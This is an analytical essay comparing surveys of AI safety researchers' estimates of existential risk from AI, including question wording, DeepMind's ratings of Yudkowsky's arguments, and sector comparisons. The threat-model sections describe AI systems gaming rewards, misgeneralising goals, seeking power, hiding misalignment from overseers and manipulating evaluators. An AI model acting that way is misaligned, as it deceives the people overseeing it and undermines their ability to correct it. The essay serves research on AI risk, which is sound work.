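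Bensinger warned that respondents might have wanted to please an author from MIRI or anchored on numbers from the forum argument. But the most prominent numbers in that argument were low: Carlsmith's 5%, 80,000 Hours' range of 1% to 10%, and the 10% threshold in Bensinger's own prediction. Anchoring on any of these would have lowered the answers. Clarke thought Bensinger's position and the forum argument were part of the explanation. Aird also suspected something distinctive about the poll, but he wouldn't have expected these causes to have such a large effect.

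### Fourteen options below 10%

Bensinger's form had a blank field for each probability. In the 2020 survey, respondents chose from a list of 33 probabilities that started at 0.0001%, rose one point at a time from 1% to 10%, and then rose in steps of five to 100%. Fourteen options were below 10% and only two were above 90%. Bensinger argued that a list like this makes low answers look normal. The low numbers also came first, and he had to scroll down three pages to reach 65%, though he doubted the order mattered much.

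The list of 33 options on the 2020 form allowed high estimates. In 2021, all answers to Question 2 that gave a single number were within two percentage points of one of those options, so respondents could have given nearly the same answers on the 2020 form, and the median would still have been 30%. If the list lowered the 2020 estimates, it did so by prompting respondents to choose lower numbers when higher ones were available.

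Suggestion can greatly change the estimates of people without settled opinions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites work by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude. When the graduates gave percentages, their median for AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the researchers showed them examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and had them complete the phrase "1 in X", and the median fell to 1 in 30 million.

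It isn't clear which answer was more distorted, because asking for a percentage may itself draw people towards numbers between 1 and 99. A member of the team expected a weaker effect among experts, since most already had views on the subject. One reader replied that even a much weaker effect could drastically change experts' estimates. The 2020 list went down to one in a million, but the median answer was still 10%, so nothing as extreme happened there. A milder effect on people torn between, say, 10% and 30% is quite plausible.

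The survey of AI researchers is another example of the effect of answer format. Respondents who divided 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad gave a mean of 9% to extremely bad ones, such as human extinction, even assuming that highly capable AI would exist. When they estimated the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment directly, without that assumption, the means were between 14% and 19%, depending on the wording. Having to assign probabilities to good outcomes as well may have led people to give a lower probability to the worst one.

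### Naming the danger

Wording alone can produce a contradiction like the one between the two surveys. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, some respondents estimated the chance that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Others estimated the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would do so. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, but its median estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for AI advances in general. The means were 19.4% and 16.2%, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. A third version, which limited the general question to the next 100 years, also had a median of 5%. The 2022 round produced the same medians for the first two versions.

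One possible reason is that a named danger is easier to imagine and therefore seems more likely. Someone asked about AI in general has to think of loss of control unprompted, and may do so only briefly.

If naming the danger also doubled the median among safety researchers, the 26% outside MIRI would correspond to about 13% on a general question, not far from the 10% of 2020. This is a rough guess, because most AI researchers have thought much less about the topic than safety researchers. But wording is the only proposed cause for which a direct comparison shows the same reversal, with higher answers to the narrower question.

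### How much of the future has to be lost

Clarke suggested that the two surveys' different terms for the outcome also affected the estimates. Some people in 2020 may have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, despite the definition, because respondents often don't read clarifications. Bensinger asked about a future with "drastically less" value than it could have had. He meant essentially the same thing, but Clarke thought his wording made the outcome sound more likely.

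The wording may also describe an outcome that really is more likely, depending on how much has to be lost. One reader of Bensinger's results asked whether "drastically less" meant a large share of the future's value or a large absolute amount. If humanity could settle many galaxies, losing even 0.1% of that future would be an enormous absolute loss. Bensinger had meant a large share, and thought the word "overall" and the form's title made this clear. He pointed out that each day of delay in settling space puts hundreds of thousands of stars permanently out of reach, so almost any small mistake would count in absolute terms.

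The reader then asked how large the share had to be. Bensinger said that losing 10% of all reachable galaxies would clearly be an existential catastrophe. The reader thought people who care about the distant future might regard 90% of the possible value as a success, and suspected that some respondents had used a threshold of 30% or 50%. Aird thought Bensinger's reading was unusual and cited the philosopher Toby Ord, who calls a catastrophe existential only if it destroys nearly all of humanity's potential. Bensinger checked Nick Bostrom's writing and found it closer to Ord's view than to his own. He decided it was perhaps good that he hadn't put his own definition on the form, though he still found it odd to say that losing 40% of the future's value wasn't an existential catastrophe.

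The threshold can change a respondent's answer substantially. Suppose a researcher sees a 10% chance that misaligned AI destroys nearly everything of value, and another 20% chance that slightly misaligned systems leave humanity with only 70% of what it could have had. She would answer 30% to Question 2 by Bensinger's standard, but 10% by Ord's.

Bensinger had left the phrase vague because he thought a failure with AGI would almost always destroy at least 98% of the future's value, so the exact threshold would not matter. But that is an assumption, and respondents who expected milder failures had to choose their own threshold. He agreed that he would probably include a number if he ran the poll again. The reader also proposed asking what fraction of the future's value people expected to be lost, which needs no threshold. The researcher in the example would answer about 16%, with 10 points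 from the near-total loss and 6 from the 20% chance of losing 30%.

The 2020 definition had a similar ambiguity, since it included futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. It also covered a nuclear war that AI could have prevented, though one of the survey's authors guessed that most participants hadn't thought of such cases. Anyone who applied the definition literally would have had good reason to give a higher number than on Bensinger's form, so its breadth makes the difference between the two surveys' estimates harder to explain.

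### What respondents wrote about the questions

Bensinger told the reader that no respondent had expressed the same confusion about "drastically less". But one respondent, who named no employer and answered 20% to both questions, had called the phrase confusing for a related reason: it could mean a wonderful future that might have been far better still, or the destruction of the world. The respondent tried to give an answer between the two readings, and would have given a lower number for destruction alone.

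Three people gave a lower alternative figure for Question 2, including the FHI respondent whose 50% became 15% on a narrower reading. Using all three lower figures reduces the mean for the whole poll from 40% to 39% and leaves the median at 30%. Two others, at FHI and Open Philanthropy, had included dangers that only loosely fit the question. Excluding all five people lowers the mean to 37% and leaves the median unchanged. The unusual readings that people disclosed therefore can't explain the difference between the surveys. Unusual readings that people didn't disclose might explain it, particularly among those with low estimates, who left fewer substantive comments.

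A MIRI respondent who answered 80% and 70% thought a lot depended on what "wanted/intended" meant in Question 2. The phrase could refer to the deployers' current values or to the values they would hold after reflection. An AI system might do exactly what a company asks for today and still produce a world that the company's managers would reject after more thought.

Question 1 was open to even more interpretations. The OpenAI respondent who distinguished handing over a blueprint from building the system would have doubled their answer on the second reading. One MIRI respondent, who expected that a solution might go unused, did not count this as too little research, but the person at CHAI or elsewhere in Berkeley who shared the worry did. Other respondents raised further points:

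- Another MIRI respondent, who answered 50% and 70%, was imagining much better alignment research but not the ideal effort in Note B.
- Someone without a stated employer, who answered 60% and 80%, might have given a higher first answer if "technical" research included philosophy and social science.
- Another person without a stated employer, who answered 25% and 30%, argued that a civilisation willing to pause for such a huge research project would also be willing to accept less competitive AI systems. That willingness alone would remove most of the risk.

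Two people who agree completely about AI could therefore give very different answers to Question 1, which makes it a poor basis for comparing employers.

The wording may have had little effect on some respondents' answers. One of the OpenAI researchers who answered 30% to Question 2 had mostly matched the questions to ones they had been thinking about for years. A respondent with no stated employer wrote that their 5% was anchored on things they had said a year or two earlier.

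One commenter wondered whether some of the highest answers came from people who had misunderstood the question, assuming that AI would be misaligned and estimating only the chance that this would ruin the future. Another replied that they knew at least one person in the field who did think disaster was that likely, and expected that the respondents had meant what they wrote. The comment from the respondent who answered 20% and 90% supports the second view, because it said that avoiding disaster would take major efforts on many things besides technical research. That is a reason to think disaster is likely, not just that misalignment would be harmful.

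### Reluctance to give high numbers

The researcher who felt uneasy about answering 65% in August 2020 worried that such a high number would make them or their community seem a bit weird. In two conversations with people they thought would be put off by high probabilities, they had unintentionally given unusually low probabilities of transformative AI arriving soon, and noticed only afterwards.

Bensinger had the impression, from talking to people at various organisations over the years, that published estimates were lower than what researchers believed. He suggested that researchers might understate the risk because calling a danger unlikely but worth attention sounds more scientific and less alarmist than calling it likely. They might also worry that high estimates would cause a panic, which could lead to badly designed regulation or encourage a race to build AI first. High estimates also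 attract more objections, which not everyone has time to answer. Bensinger compared this with early 2020, when he thought many scientists understated the risk of Covid.

Aird objected that if people lower their estimates only when they have to put their names to them, anonymous surveys should produce high numbers. But three earlier anonymous surveys, including the 2020 scenario survey, had produced notably lower numbers than Bensinger's. The researcher who had answered 65% replied that caution in public could also affect anonymous answers. If worried experts keep quiet, the consensus will look lower than it is, and less expert respondents who defer to it will give estimates that are too low even in private.

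That may be true, but respondents in 2021 could see the same cautious public estimates, so reluctance can explain the difference between the surveys only if it was weaker that year. The 2021 respondents did know that Bensinger considered the risk high, so they had little reason to fear that 65% would seem strange to him.

Another difficulty is that Bensinger's questions did not specify whether respondents should give estimates based on their own reasoning or adjust them for what other people think. A person can honestly give a different answer to each. Aird described his 4% for Question 1 in *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* as his view after considering everything, including other people's opinions. He predicted that the respondents' mean would be 14%, and found the gap a bit weird because he expected them to know much more about the subject than he did. A reader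 suggested asking for both kinds of estimate and predicted that the adjusted ones would be closer together.

### Quoting the results as expert opinion

Rohin Shah, who had commented on Bensinger's draft questions, summarised the poll for the Alignment Newsletter and warned readers not to conclude much from it about the actual risk. Shah called the numbers "ridiculously non-robust", pointed to their many selection biases, and asked people not to link to the poll with the line "experts predict 30% chance of doom from AI". The 2020 scenario survey came out a week later, and Shah saw its respondents' disagreement about scenarios as another reason not to take the poll too seriously.

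A commenter in the forum argument over Carlsmith's report drew on the poll when they wrote that Carlsmith, 80,000 Hours and some other published sources put the risk at about 3%, while AI safety researchers were now at about 30%. Using the 2020 median of 10% instead would have reduced the apparent gap from a factor of ten to about three.

The same commenter thought both sides had predictable biases, because low estimates protect an organisation's credibility and people who are very worried about AI are more likely to work on AI safety. Another commenter doubted that simply lowering the researchers' estimates would correct for this self-selection. If everyone's estimate is the truth plus random error, the field will attract people whose estimates are too high, and its average will be too high as well. But if some people notice warning signs sooner, they may have joined early because they were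 right.

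## What DeepMind's safety researchers said as a group

No answer in the 2021 poll can be identified as coming from DeepMind, and the 2020 scenario survey was probably never sent to researchers there. But members of DeepMind's safety team have published several documents comparing their views on AI risk. Although these documents give very few probabilities, they include the kind of reasoning that is mostly missing from OpenAI's answers in the poll.

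### Eight researchers rate Yudkowsky's arguments

In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He thought that researchers, with the techniques they had, were not on course to build a powerful system that would reliably leave anyone alive. He was not asking for a perfectly aligned AI or a proof of safety.

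Two months later, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind's alignment team published *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). In it, eight members of the team, speaking only for themselves, rated Yudkowsky's arguments "agree", "mostly agree", "unclear", "mostly disagree" or "disagree". The table lists the claims that drew the most agreement and the most disagreement.

| Yudkowsky's claim | Team's reaction |
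|---|---|
| AI will not stop at human ability or human learning speed | Most agreement |
| A superintelligent AI with the wrong goals could easily take over | Most agreement |
| Methods that solve the problems people want solved will also work on problems they would rather leave unsolved | Most agreement |
| Some problems may first appear only in dangerous situations | Most agreement |
| Training a system on a precise, simple goal does not make it pursue that goal | Most agreement |
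| No reliable measure exists of whether an output is aligned | Most agreement |
| Accepting correction goes against the grain for a system that reasons from consequences | Most agreement |
| A powerful AI will consider options that people can't foresee | Most agreement |
| People can contain only fairly weak AI, because the operators themselves are a weak point | Most agreement |
| Someone must use AI for a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else from building a deadly one | Most disagreement |
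| Researchers confuse building an AI that accepts correction with building one that acts on humanity's ideal values by itself | Most disagreement |
| Nobody knows how to teach people to notice deadly problems for themselves | Most disagreement |
| A world that was going to survive would probably have a plan by now | Most disagreement |

Krakovna listed another 16 claims as the most controversial within the team. The remaining 14 are in none of the three groups.

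The team agreed with Yudkowsky most about what advanced AI would be like and least about what people could do about it. Members accepted that somebody has to end the period of acute danger, but they didn't think this required a "pivotal act", meaning one decisive act by a small group. One suggested that AI would be better used to devise regulation, explain the risks or speed up alignment research. Replying to a reader, a team member said they did not expect such strategies to eliminate the risk, only to reduce it more than a pivotal act would.

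Cooperation was among the controversial subjects. Yudkowsky argued that the world can't just decide not to build AGI. One member thought an agreement between Western labs was feasible and might buy enough time. Another thought cooperation was very hard and unlikely, but noted that extreme circumstances can change politics greatly. Yudkowsky also argued that weak or narrow AI systems would not be enough to end the danger. Of the five members whose comments on this claim appear in the post, two agreed and three disagreed.

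Some technical claims divided the team too. Yudkowsky expects an AI system's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does. One member agreed. Another mostly agreed, but took some hope from people, whose good behaviour does seem to carry over. Comments on whether AI will think in utterly alien ways ranged from agreement (for highly intelligent AI) to disagreement.

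The ratings probably make the team appear to agree with Yudkowsky more than it did. Krakovna noticed that people often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how much danger followed from it, and thought it would have been better to score the two separately. For example, one member agreed that accepting correction doesn't come naturally to a system that reasons from consequences, but rejected what they took to be Yudkowsky's further view, that every AI system tends towards reasoning purely that way. On eight of the 43 arguments, at least one member mostly agreed but called the argument misleading.

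Krakovna also sorted the ratings for each argument from agreement to disagreement, so readers can't trace one person's ratings across the arguments. The team may have included one member who accepted nearly all the arguments and another who rejected most of them, or eight people who each objected to different ones. Those two teams would probably give quite different risk estimates.

### What the ratings show about MIRI

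The ratings compare the views of eight people at DeepMind with those of one person at MIRI, but they do show that several of Yudkowsky's main premises were shared outside MIRI. A group at a leading lab also thought that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals could easily take over. That claim is about what would happen if such a system existed, so someone can accept it and still think that developers will probably avoid building one.

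DeepMind's ratings reveal much less about MIRI's other researchers, who never published ratings of the same list. In the 2021 poll, the five MIRI respondents' answers to Question 2 ranged from 66% to 98%, and the respondent at 66% may well have had doubts about some of Yudkowsky's arguments. Krakovna had hoped other groups would repeat the exercise, and a few people asked her for the template, but as far as she could tell, no other group repeated it. If MIRI's staff had rated the list too, their ratings could have shown whether they differed from DeepMind's team on the technical premises or mainly on how likely disaster was.

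In a later review of the post, Krakovna expected that the team's ratings had stayed about the same or moved slightly towards disagreement, though she had not asked them again. She had become somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation, and thought language models reasoned surprisingly little from consequences, given how capable they were.

### The path to catastrophe the team considered most likely

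In November 2022, eight members of the team published *Clarifying AI X-risk* (Kenton, Shah and colleagues, 2022), which returned to the question from the 2020 scenario survey, but for misaligned AI only. They assumed that misaligned AI had caused an existential catastrophe and looked for the most likely explanation that all of them found plausible. They first reviewed ten accounts, which they called threat models, and sorted them by what goes wrong technically and how that leads to catastrophe. Most were already published, but one, by Rohin Shah, first appeared in the review.

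They distinguished two technical causes. The first is specification gaming, where a system exploits a flaw in the feedback it receives during training. Google DeepMind (2020) gives the example of a simulated robot that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the robot turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

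The second cause is goal misgeneralisation, in which the feedback is correct but the system learns a different goal that happened to earn the same reward in training. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with one that took a wrong order, the agent followed it anyway, although it was losing points. It still navigated well, but the goal it had learned was apparently to follow the other agent.

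To separate the two, Kenton and colleagues counted feedback as good if it rewarded exactly the outputs that a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. Under this strict definition, one wrongly rewarded example among millions makes a failure count as specification gaming, even if that example made no difference. The definition is also lenient, because rewarding a system for behaving well counts as good feedback even when the system behaves well only to hide its intentions.

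The team's own account combines both causes and goes roughly as follows:

1. Developers keep scaling up deep learning models and train them further on human feedback. Few additional breakthroughs are needed to reach AGI.
2. Through flawed feedback and goal misgeneralisation, this produces a system that compares possible plans by their consequences and picks the best one for a goal that nobody intended.
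3. The system seeks power, because having more options helps with almost any goal.
4. It hides this while people could still correct it. Researchers call this deceptive alignment.
5. Interpretability tools are not good enough to expose the deception, and the people in charge don't respond adequately to earlier warning signs.

Kenton and colleagues considered this closest to a story by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, which they summarise in their *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022). In their summary, a company in a hurry trains a model called Alex on many different tasks and takes only the most obvious safety precautions. Alex gets high ratings from human evaluators and learns to plan creatively over long periods. It also comes to understand its evaluators and the fact that it is a model in training. It can then earn more reward by manipulating the evaluators while appearing honest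 than by being honest. Once copies of Alex are doing much of the world's research, human control weakens and Alex has reason to take over permanently.

Four other accounts had the same two causes and also ended with a misaligned system seeking power: Joe Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, Paul Christiano's story of influence-seeking systems, and separate accounts by Richard Ngo of OpenAI and Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Kenton and colleagues concluded that alignment researchers agreed more than their arguments with each other suggested, and that they still disagreed about how difficult the problem is and what would count as solving it. If so, people at different employers could describe much the same disaster but give it very different probabilities.

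The team was more doubtful about an account by Nate Soares of MIRI. Soares expected that an AI system's abilities would at some point suddenly extend to almost everything, and that the methods keeping it aligned would fail at the same time. The team thought his account highlighted a central problem, but they found little explicit argument for his view beyond an analogy with human evolution, and little evidence of such jumps in machine learning so far.

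They also shared Bensinger's worry that splitting the risk into a series of claims may have made Carlsmith's 5% estimate too low.

### How this compares with the 2020 scenarios

The team's account is closest to Christiano's more violent story, one of the five scenarios in the 2020 survey. In both, training rewards a power-seeking system for behaving well. The team's account could also end like the superintelligence scenario if one system became far more capable than the others, but it doesn't depend on a sudden jump in ability. Kenton and colleagues left out war and misuse because they considered only risks with a mainly technical source, so the omission doesn't show whether they thought misalignment was more dangerous than war.

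The team put Christiano's slower scenario, in which society loses control by pursuing goals that are easy to measure, in a separate category. In that scenario, many systems that people depend on and can't easily turn off cause the catastrophe. A commenter on *Clarifying AI X-risk* thought this more likely than the team's own account because it needs fewer assumptions. Human feedback already rewards outputs that fool people, so a system could learn to deceive without planning to seize power. One team member, speaking only for themselves, disagreed and guessed that a misalignment catastrophe was about 20 times as likely to involve explicit deception as not.

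Those odds leave only about 5% for misalignment catastrophes without explicit deception. In 2020, the median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios roughly equal weight, so Christiano's slow scenario received about a third of their total. The categories don't match exactly, since a slow loss of control might also involve deception. Still, this author seems to have been much more confident about the form of the catastrophe than the 2020 respondents were as a group.

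The team as a whole gave no probability for any of this. Kenton and colleagues said their choice of the most likely path did not depend on how likely a catastrophe was. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna personally put the chance that AI causes human extinction within 15 years at around 10%. That is twice the 2020 survey's median for any AI-caused existential catastrophe within 50 years, even though extinction is a narrower outcome and 15 years is a much shorter period. Nothing indicates that Krakovna's colleagues shared this estimate.

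### Published assumptions in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plans for preventing severe harm from AI. Five of its thirty authors had also worked on *Clarifying AI X-risk*. The plans depend on five assumptions about how AI will develop:

- Developers will keep using roughly the current methods for the foreseeable future.
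- AI will not stop improving when it reaches human ability, so people will need help from AI systems to supervise it.
- The timing is very uncertain, but powerful AI by 2030 is plausible. Safety measures should therefore be easy to add to current training methods at short notice.
- AI may speed up the research that produces better AI, leaving people little time to react.
- Ability will not jump far ahead of what developers put in, such as computing power and research effort. Progress could still be very fast by the calendar.

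The second assumption matches one of the claims the team had agreed with most in 2022. The last assumption is the one furthest from Soares's expectations. If ability grows fairly smoothly, researchers can test their methods on each generation of systems and fix what fails before the next. Shah and colleagues admit that a single leap from chatbots to a system that makes all human work obsolete would very likely bring a major problem they had not foreseen. They leave the dangers specific to superintelligence to later research.

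The plans concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They leave out mistakes, in which an AI system does harm without knowing it, because ordinary safety engineering should make severe cases rare. They also leave out structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. These risks include a gradual loss of human control, so the plans don't cover something very like Christiano's slow scenario. The thirty authors excluded structural risks because a developer can do little about them without new norms and institutions, so the exclusion doesn't mean they considered that scenario unlikely. They described governance as at least as important as the technical work.

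The 2025 paper is a company plan with thirty authors, so it is a poor guide to what each of them believes, and its scope partly reflects what the company is able to do. But it remains the team's position. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar called it the best place to read the team's overall vision and reported that the team now focused more on getting safety measures into Google's products.

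Shah, who leads the team, spoke more directly about the size of the risk in an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in December 2025 and released the following June, stressing that the opinions were his own. He thought catastrophic misalignment plausible enough to justify a lot of work, but had seen no convincing argument that it would happen by default. He argued, for instance, that training a system on results after a week might teach it to cheat for a high score by the end of the week, whereas taking over the world only makes sense for much longer-term goals. Shah conceded that short-term cheating might develop into such goals, but didn't think people should expect it to.

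Shah also expected many problems to show up early enough for researchers to work on them, though a clever system might behave well until it was strong enough to succeed. Current models' good behaviour did little to reassure him, because he had always worried about systems whose reasoning people couldn't follow, and he didn't think those existed yet. He accepted Yudkowsky's case as a reason to think misaligned goals were plausible but didn't see how it made them extremely likely. His colleagues had raised similar objections in 2022, agreeing with many of the arguments but not with how much danger followed from them.

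Wiblin, who conducted the interview, said most people in AI safety expect AI systems to end up with catastrophically wrong goals unless there is a massive effort to prevent it, and he presented Shah as disagreeing with them. The 2021 poll doesn't show whether most of the field believes this, because respondents could take into account whatever effort they expected. But 25 of the 43 people who gave a single number for Question 2 answered below 50%. Shah gave no number, and someone who thinks a catastrophe is plausible but not the default outcome could answer 5% or 30%, so his view could be close to the median respondent's.

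## Comparisons of company, academic and nonprofit researchers since 2023

In the 2021 poll, technical safety researchers at OpenAI gave lower risk estimates than those at FHI and CHAI, but the comparison involved only ten people. No later survey seems to have published separate probability estimates from safety researchers inside and outside the labs. Several have compared answers by employer on related questions, such as which precautions labs should take, what worries researchers most and whether they trust AI companies. The results are inconsistent, largely because "academic" and "industry" cover different people in each survey.

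### Support for safety practices

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) came closest to surveying the same kinds of people as the 2021 poll. Schuett had also worked on the 2020 scenario survey. In April and May 2023, the team invited 92 specialists in AI safety and governance to rate 50 statements about what labs should do, and 51 responded. The sector groups were 25 people from labs, 13 from academia and 13 from civil society (nonprofits and think tanks), though respondents could choose more than one sector. The lab category included Microsoft and Meta as well as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

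Ratings ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table gives the mean for all the statements and for five of them.

| What labs should do | Labs | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| All statements | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Accept scrutiny from other labs | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Give independent researchers access to deployed models | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Notify affected parties before deployment | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
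| Notify other labs before deployment | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Notify a government body before deployment | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Lab staff agreed with the statements most on average, but this may not mean that they took the dangers at least as seriously as everyone else. The team drew some of the statements from what labs already did or had announced, so lab staff were partly endorsing their own employers' policies. Agreement is also weak evidence of how likely a respondent thinks catastrophe is. A researcher who puts the risk at 2% may favour testing models for dangerous abilities just as strongly as one who puts it at 50%, because the possible harm far outweighs the expense of testing.

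The difference in averages is less certain than the reported p-value of under 0.001 suggests. Schuett and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares each member of one group with each member of the other and counts the pairs. Twenty-five people from labs and 13 from academia form 325 pairs, but the published count is 325,295. The test must therefore have treated individual ratings as if each came from a different person, although each person gave up to 50. Someone who ticks "strongly agree" out of habit would count dozens of times. Schuett and colleagues warn that the groups are small, and they found no significant difference between sectors on any single statement.

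Lab staff were less supportive of some of the practices that would burden their employers most. Their mean rating for pausing development when a model shows dangerous capabilities was 1.4, compared with 1.9 among everyone else, and they were the group least supportive of notifying governments. But they supported outside checks by other labs and by independent researchers more than the other groups did. With 50 statements and so few respondents, a few gaps this size could appear by chance.

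### Safety researchers and everyone else

Whether someone works on AI safety seems to predict their opinion much better than whether they work at a university or a company. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe), Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. About 10% (111 people) responded, of whom two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the table gives the mean ratings for six of them.

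| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
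| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and industry respondents differed by 0.3 points on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, and both scored at least 1.7 points higher than the safety researchers. Across all nine statements, academics and industry respondents never differed by more than 0.43 points. Industry respondents were slightly more inclined to call the risks overstated, but slightly less inclined to think that safety work wastes time.

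The groups were smaller than the total of 111 implies. All nine means for safety researchers fit a group of seven (1.57, for instance, is 11 divided by 7), and the industry means fit a group of 14. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, with which Field was also affiliated. People who apply for an AI safety fellowship have usually already decided that the risks aren't overstated, and fellows who had worked together may also have influenced each other.

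The industry column also provides almost no information about safety staff at labs. Respondents described their current work as academic research, industry engineering or research, or AI safety. A safety researcher at OpenAI fitted both of the last two descriptions and would probably have chosen AI safety. The 14 people in industry were more likely to be engineers and researchers with other specialities, at any kind of company.

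Many of the academics knew little about the arguments for AI risk. Seventy per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would have reason to gain power and avoid being switched off. Field found that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas, and concluded that better explanations were needed. Unfamiliarity may make people less worried, but those who find the subject far-fetched also have little reason to read about it.

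### What worries researchers most

A far larger survey found no difference between academia and industry in how often researchers named existential risk as their main worry. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 authors of recent AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited. The University College London team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer, 3.4% named existential risk and 10.6% named malicious use, the most common worry.

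Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share of respondents who named existential risk was consistent between academia and industry. The researchers who ran the survey had expected opinions to differ by sector because organisations have different incentives. Karanam was the main person who sorted the written answers into categories.

The finding rests on fewer people than the size of the survey suggests. About 125 respondents named existential risk. Of the whole sample, 77% worked at universities or research organisations and 23% in industry or government. If the same split held among the 125, fewer than 30 of them worked outside research institutions. With so few people, a true difference of one percentage point, almost a third of 3.4%, could easily go undetected. The industry group also included anyone at a company who had recently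 authored an AI paper, and it is unclear how many of them worked at a lab, let alone on safety there.

Asking researchers for their one main worry is also a poor substitute for asking them for a probability. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of human extinction but thinks AI-assisted fraud is certain might well name fraud. The existential risk figure also depends on the categories, because the team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. Adding all four gives about 10%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one category. O'Donovan and colleagues object to surveys that ask for probabilities because they think the numbers conceal how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. Their own question avoids false precision, but it can't show whether people in industry and academia would put the risk at 1% or 20%.

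### Trust in AI companies

Since 2023, researchers at different types of employer have differed most clearly in their trust in companies. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,013 people in the United States who had written or presented work for one of 21 AI conferences. The survey ran between August and October 2024. Sixty per cent of respondents at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Too few respondents worked at nonprofits to report their answers separately.

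People at companies may know about precautions that outsiders can't see, or they may be reluctant to think badly of their own industry. People who distrust companies may also avoid working for them. The survey can't separate these explanations. Its private-company group also included many kinds of companies besides the AI labs.

Trust could nevertheless affect risk estimates. Suppose two safety researchers agree that a dangerous model is 40% likely to get through development with a serious hidden flaw. The one at a university thinks there is a 50% chance that the company would release it anyway, while the one at the company thinks the chance is 25%. Their estimates of disaster would be 20% and 10%, although they agree about the technical problem. Several respondents to the 2021 poll worried that a company might ignore a working solution, so differences in trust may have influenced their answers.

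### Interviews with lab and academic researchers

Researchers at labs sounded more alarmed than academics in an interview study from August and September 2025. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at a frontier AI company (defined as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI), and four had done so before. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and were about AI systems that do AI research themselves. If each such system designs a better successor, progress might become too fast for people to follow.

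Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those who accepted that it might happen but were not very concerned were mostly academics. Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to systems that could do this through steady improvements, while academics more often thought major obstacles remained. One lab researcher, however, expected gradual change and objected to treating self-improvement as something that suddenly starts working.

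Everyone at a frontier company reported regular discussions at work about AI improving itself, and one was impressed by how openly the leaders raised their worries. In academia, according to participants, a person who brought up the subject risked losing funding or being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The interviewees had several explanations for the divide:

- Lab staff have watched the systems improve at first hand, and one former employee recalled a series of arguments about AI's limits that had turned out to be wrong.
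- Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, in a field with a long record of broken promises.
- Firm believers in advanced AI leave universities for labs.
- Labs depend on investors, and so have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do.

The 2021 poll did not rule out the same kinds of explanation. Participants also reported that their colleagues tended to think as they did. These impressions from 25 people help describe what each workplace felt like, but they can't replace surveying the colleagues directly.

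The apparent conflict between the interviews and the 2021 poll may come from the different kinds of academic they sampled. University researchers gave the higher estimates in the poll, but they were mainly from FHI and CHAI, where people had come to work on the dangers of advanced AI. Most of the academics whom Field and colleagues interviewed were professors and doctoral students in ordinary machine learning. Safety researchers at a lab might easily be less worried than CHAI's researchers and much more worried than researchers in a typical computer science department. A survey that groups both kinds of academic together could show a gap in either direction, depending on the mix.

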